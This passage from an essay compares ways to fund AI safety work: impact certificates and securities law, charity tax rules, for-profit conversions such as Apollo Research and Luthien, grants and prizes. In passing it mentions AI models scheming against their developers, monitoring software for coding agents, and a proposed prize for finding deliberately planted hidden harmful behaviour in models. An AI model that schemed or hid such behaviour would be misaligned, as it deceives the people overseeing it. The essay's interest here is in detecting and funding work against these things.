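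The law is still unsettled. The 2026 interpretation replaced SEC staff guidance from 2019, but the SEC invited comments and may revise it. The interpretation doesn't replace the Howey test, which courts will continue to apply. There seems to be no official ruling on impact certificates. In 2023 Alexander wrote on Astral Codex Ten that supporters of impact markets had sought guidance for years without a clear answer. Lawyers had finally told the Future Fund that the markets were legal if they admitted only accredited investors, but Alexander thought these lawyers worked for FTX and didn't fully trust them. He promised to refund up to $20,000 if the government stopped the round.

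#### Who can invest

Many exemptions from registration are open only or mainly to accredited investors, according to the SEC's *Accredited Investors* (2024). A person can qualify with a net worth of more than $1 million, not counting their home, or with an income above $200,000 ($300,000 for a couple) in each of the past two years, if they expect it to continue. Some people qualify through professional licences instead. The SEC warns in its *Investor Bulletin* that sellers in these private offerings don't have to make the usual disclosures and that investors can lose everything they invest.

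Wealth is a poor guide to who understands AI safety. A researcher who earns $120,000 a year may know better than a millionaire whether an interpretability method will work, but usually can't invest. Taft's *U.S. House of Representatives Passes Bill To Expand Definition of "Accredited Investor"*, a law firm's summary, describes the INVEST Act, a bill that would let people qualify as accredited investors by passing a free examination. Researchers would have to study for it, because it would test general financial knowledge, but they could qualify whatever their income.

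### Why a charity can't pay its owners

A charity has no owners in the sense that a company does. Federal tax law forbids it to pass any of its net earnings to insiders, meaning people with control or influence over it, such as directors. It may benefit other private people only incidentally, in proportion to the good it does for the public. The Congressional Research Service explains both rules in *The Prohibitions on Private Inurement & Benefit by Tax-Exempt Organizations* (2026). A charity that breaks either rule can lose its tax exemption.

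This matters for the 37.5% of the shares that the interpretability team keeps. If the team is a charity, the $375,000 belongs to the charity, which can pay the founders reasonable salaries, but they can't divide the money among themselves. If the charity pays a director $375,000 when $100,000 would have been fair, the director owes a 25% tax on the excess $275,000, or $68,750, and another $550,000 if the director doesn't return the excess in time. Other managers who knowingly approved the payment can owe up to $20,000.

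Retroactive funders are often charities too. If one pays $625,000 to an investor who keeps the profit, it must be able to argue that this private gain is incidental to the tool's public benefit. The gain may well be incidental, since charities routinely buy things from businesses, but that depends on the facts of each case.

Private foundations, which get their money from a few donors, face stricter rules. The Congressional Research Service notes that a sale between a foundation and one of its major donors generally counts as self-dealing, even at a fair price. So a foundation probably couldn't buy a certificate from the person who endowed it.

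### What charity dollars solve

Charity dollars avoid most of these problems because investors have already donated the money and can't keep any profit. *Impact markets made concrete*, Manifund's 2026 proposal, compares this to investing inside a donor-advised fund. The money stays with charities, and an investor who can't profit personally probably doesn't hold an investment contract. Nobody seems to have tested in court whether control over a larger charitable balance could count as profit.

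Donors can also deduct the original gift from their taxable income. A donor who pays a top rate of 37% and can claim the full deduction gives up $6,300 after tax to put $10,000 into certificates. If the certificates are later worth $62,500, the donor can direct all of it to charity without paying tax on the gain, but gets no second deduction.

Investors can never take their money back, whether to pay for an emergency or to enjoy a profit. People who were going to donate anyway give up little, but professional investors who might research projects carefully for a return have no reason to take part. The remaining investors lose only influence over future giving when they choose badly, which weakens the argument that a market penalizes poor judgment.

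Founders also face legal and tax questions, even when investors pay with charity dollars. A founder who runs a charity is an insider however the investors paid. For people who do a project on their own, Astral Codex Ten guessed in 2023 that the funding would be ordinary taxable income and advised them to ask an accountant.

### Setting up a company instead

Austin Chen suggests instead that founders set up ordinary companies, so that small funders can buy real shares and large funders can later pay prizes for good work. Large funders could also commit in advance to buying a product, or invest later at a higher price and buy out some early shareholders.

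Company shares are certainly securities, so using them doesn't remove the limits on who can invest. But it replaces uncertain law with rules that startup lawyers know. It also settles who gets the credit, since each founder and employee owns a definite number of shares.

*Don't default to nonprofit*, Carol's July 2026 post for Manifund, gives general reasons to consider starting a company. Companies can raise money by selling shares, which charities can't, and they learn from customers within days whether a product is useful, while a nonprofit may wait 3 to 12 months to hear from its donors. Carol advises founders to ask who benefits from their work and whether any of those people can pay. A nonprofit can also charge customers, as Manifund does with its 5% fee on donations.

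Manifund has a stake in this argument because it helps run Surplus, an incubator for startups. Chen is also frustrated with fundraising. In the comments on Carol's post, he describes waiting weeks or months because two funders each asked why the other wasn't paying for his projects.

#### A team with no customers

The interpretability team plans to release its tool for free, so it has no revenue. Suppose it sets up a company, sells shares for $100,000 and wins a $1 million prize. If the company can deduct its $100,000 in costs, it pays the 21% federal corporate tax on the remaining $900,000, or $189,000, which leaves $811,000 for the shareholders.

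The investor still needs $625,000, so the share the investor must own rises from 62.5% to 77%. The founders' payout falls from $375,000 to $186,000, before any tax of their own. The lowest prize that would attract an investor rises from $625,000 to about $765,000. To leave the founders as well off as before, a funder would also have to pay the government's share.

The team would also lose access to tax-deductible donations. Carol estimates that the deduction makes a nonprofit up to 59% richer, because a donor who pays 37% tax can give $1 for every 63 cents of spending money they give up. She argues that a 10% better chance of growing tenfold would be worth "way more". That chance would raise the organisation's expected size by 90%, which is more than 59% but not overwhelmingly more. A small research team that doesn't want to grow tenfold would gain nothing from that chance.

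Forming a company doesn't solve the problem of the missing buyer either. If the company has no customers, its shares are worth only what a large funder may later pay for them or award in prizes. Chen's plan depends on large funders becoming good at judging finished work. He accepts that this would take teams of smart grantmakers, but the field is already short of them.

A commenter who works at Longview Philanthropy doubted that companies are better at giving credit, since chief executives often earn far more than engineers who contributed more. The commenter added that nonprofits can pay well, citing the head of the Gates Foundation, who earns $1.7 million a year. A charity that pays that much may owe a 21% tax on the part above $1 million, or $147,000. It also can't offer shares, which is how startup founders usually get rich.

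#### A team with customers

Apollo Research, which tests AI models for signs that they are scheming against their developers, began as a nonprofit. Apollo Research (2026) announced in January 2026 that it was becoming a public benefit corporation, a company whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose against the interests of shareholders. It had found growing demand for its work and was developing a product to monitor AI coding agents. Its investors included Macroscopic Ventures, an AI safety funder that also makes grants. Philanthropy still funds part of its research.

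The new company had to buy the nonprofit's intellectual property, so it hired an outside firm to value it and paid the nonprofit that amount. The nonprofit's early donors don't seem to have received anything. Manifund's regrantors had given $335,000 in late 2023, and Manifund estimates that this money would have grown about tenfold if it had been invested in shares. Chen's plan rewards early backers only if the founders set up a company from the start.

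Luthien, a smaller AI safety group, switched for speed. It says it had joined a startup programme that required it to be a company, that grants were too slow for its market, and that it was still waiting for the tax authorities to approve it for tax-deductible donations.

#### Owners who want profits

Shareholders may want the company to do something more profitable than safety research, and being a public benefit corporation offers limited protection against this. That status makes it harder for shareholders to sue directors who put the mission first, but TIME reports, in an article on Anthropic's structure, that the public has no obvious way to sue directors who neglect it. The legal publication Lawfare argues that such a company can treat its public purpose as a pretext.

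Investors can also push for changes before they invest. SoftBank made part of its $40 billion investment in OpenAI conditional on a restructuring, according to *The OpenAI Governance Transition*, and OpenAI became a public benefit corporation in October 2025. The attorneys general of California and Delaware insisted that a nonprofit foundation stay in charge, but few small companies would get that much attention from officials.

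Apollo reserves the third and sixth seats on its board for directors who are independent of the company and its funders and are allowed to put the mission first. That is one of three seats now and two of six later, so the other directors can outvote them. Luthien's founders hold shares with seven times the usual voting rights, which would let them outvote everyone else as long as they owned more than an eighth of the company. These shares protect the mission from investors but not from the founders. Luthien's rules also allow for an independent mission director, but the company has put off appointing one.

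Marius Hobbhahn, who runs Apollo, has warned that founders can easily rationalise each step away from their mission. *Why AI Safety should be for-profit?* collects this and other objections, including Kat Woods's point that customers usually care about their own lives and not about improving the world. A company that sells monitoring software will probably build what its customers want, and they may want protection from embarrassing mistakes more than from catastrophe. If donors owned all the shares, this pressure would be weaker, but the company would lose the large pool of private investment that made the idea attractive.

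### When to use each

A grant is best when a team needs both early money and other people's trust. For example, a team that tests unreleased models for dangerous abilities has to hire staff before the first test, and AI companies won't give it access unless they know who is involved and who is paying. Much of what it finds may have to stay confidential, so outside investors would struggle to judge its work, and having many teams compete would be a security risk.

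A prize works well when judges can check the result and many capable people have the time and money to try. A sponsor could train models with hidden harmful behaviour and offer $500,000 to whoever finds the most of it in models that no entrant has seen. The organisers would know the right answers, and thousands of engineers could make a first attempt in their spare time.

Impact markets suit open-ended work that outsiders understand better than the funder does. Software for safety researchers is a good candidate, because researchers can often tell that they need a tool before any grantmaker can. A funder could deposit $3 million with a third party, publish examples of what it would pay for, and set a date for judging. At the prices in the earlier example, that would support about fifteen teams needing $100,000 each. The funder would have to screen the proposals for danger, though most such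 tools carry little risk.

The investors would need time as well as knowledge. The commenter from Longview thinks that regrantors need to spend about a fifth of their working week to do the job well, and that many give away too little. Researchers who invested charity dollars would have the same problem, so the funder might have to pay them for their time. If the funder couldn't commit the $3 million in advance, it would do better to give some of those researchers budgets for ordinary grants.
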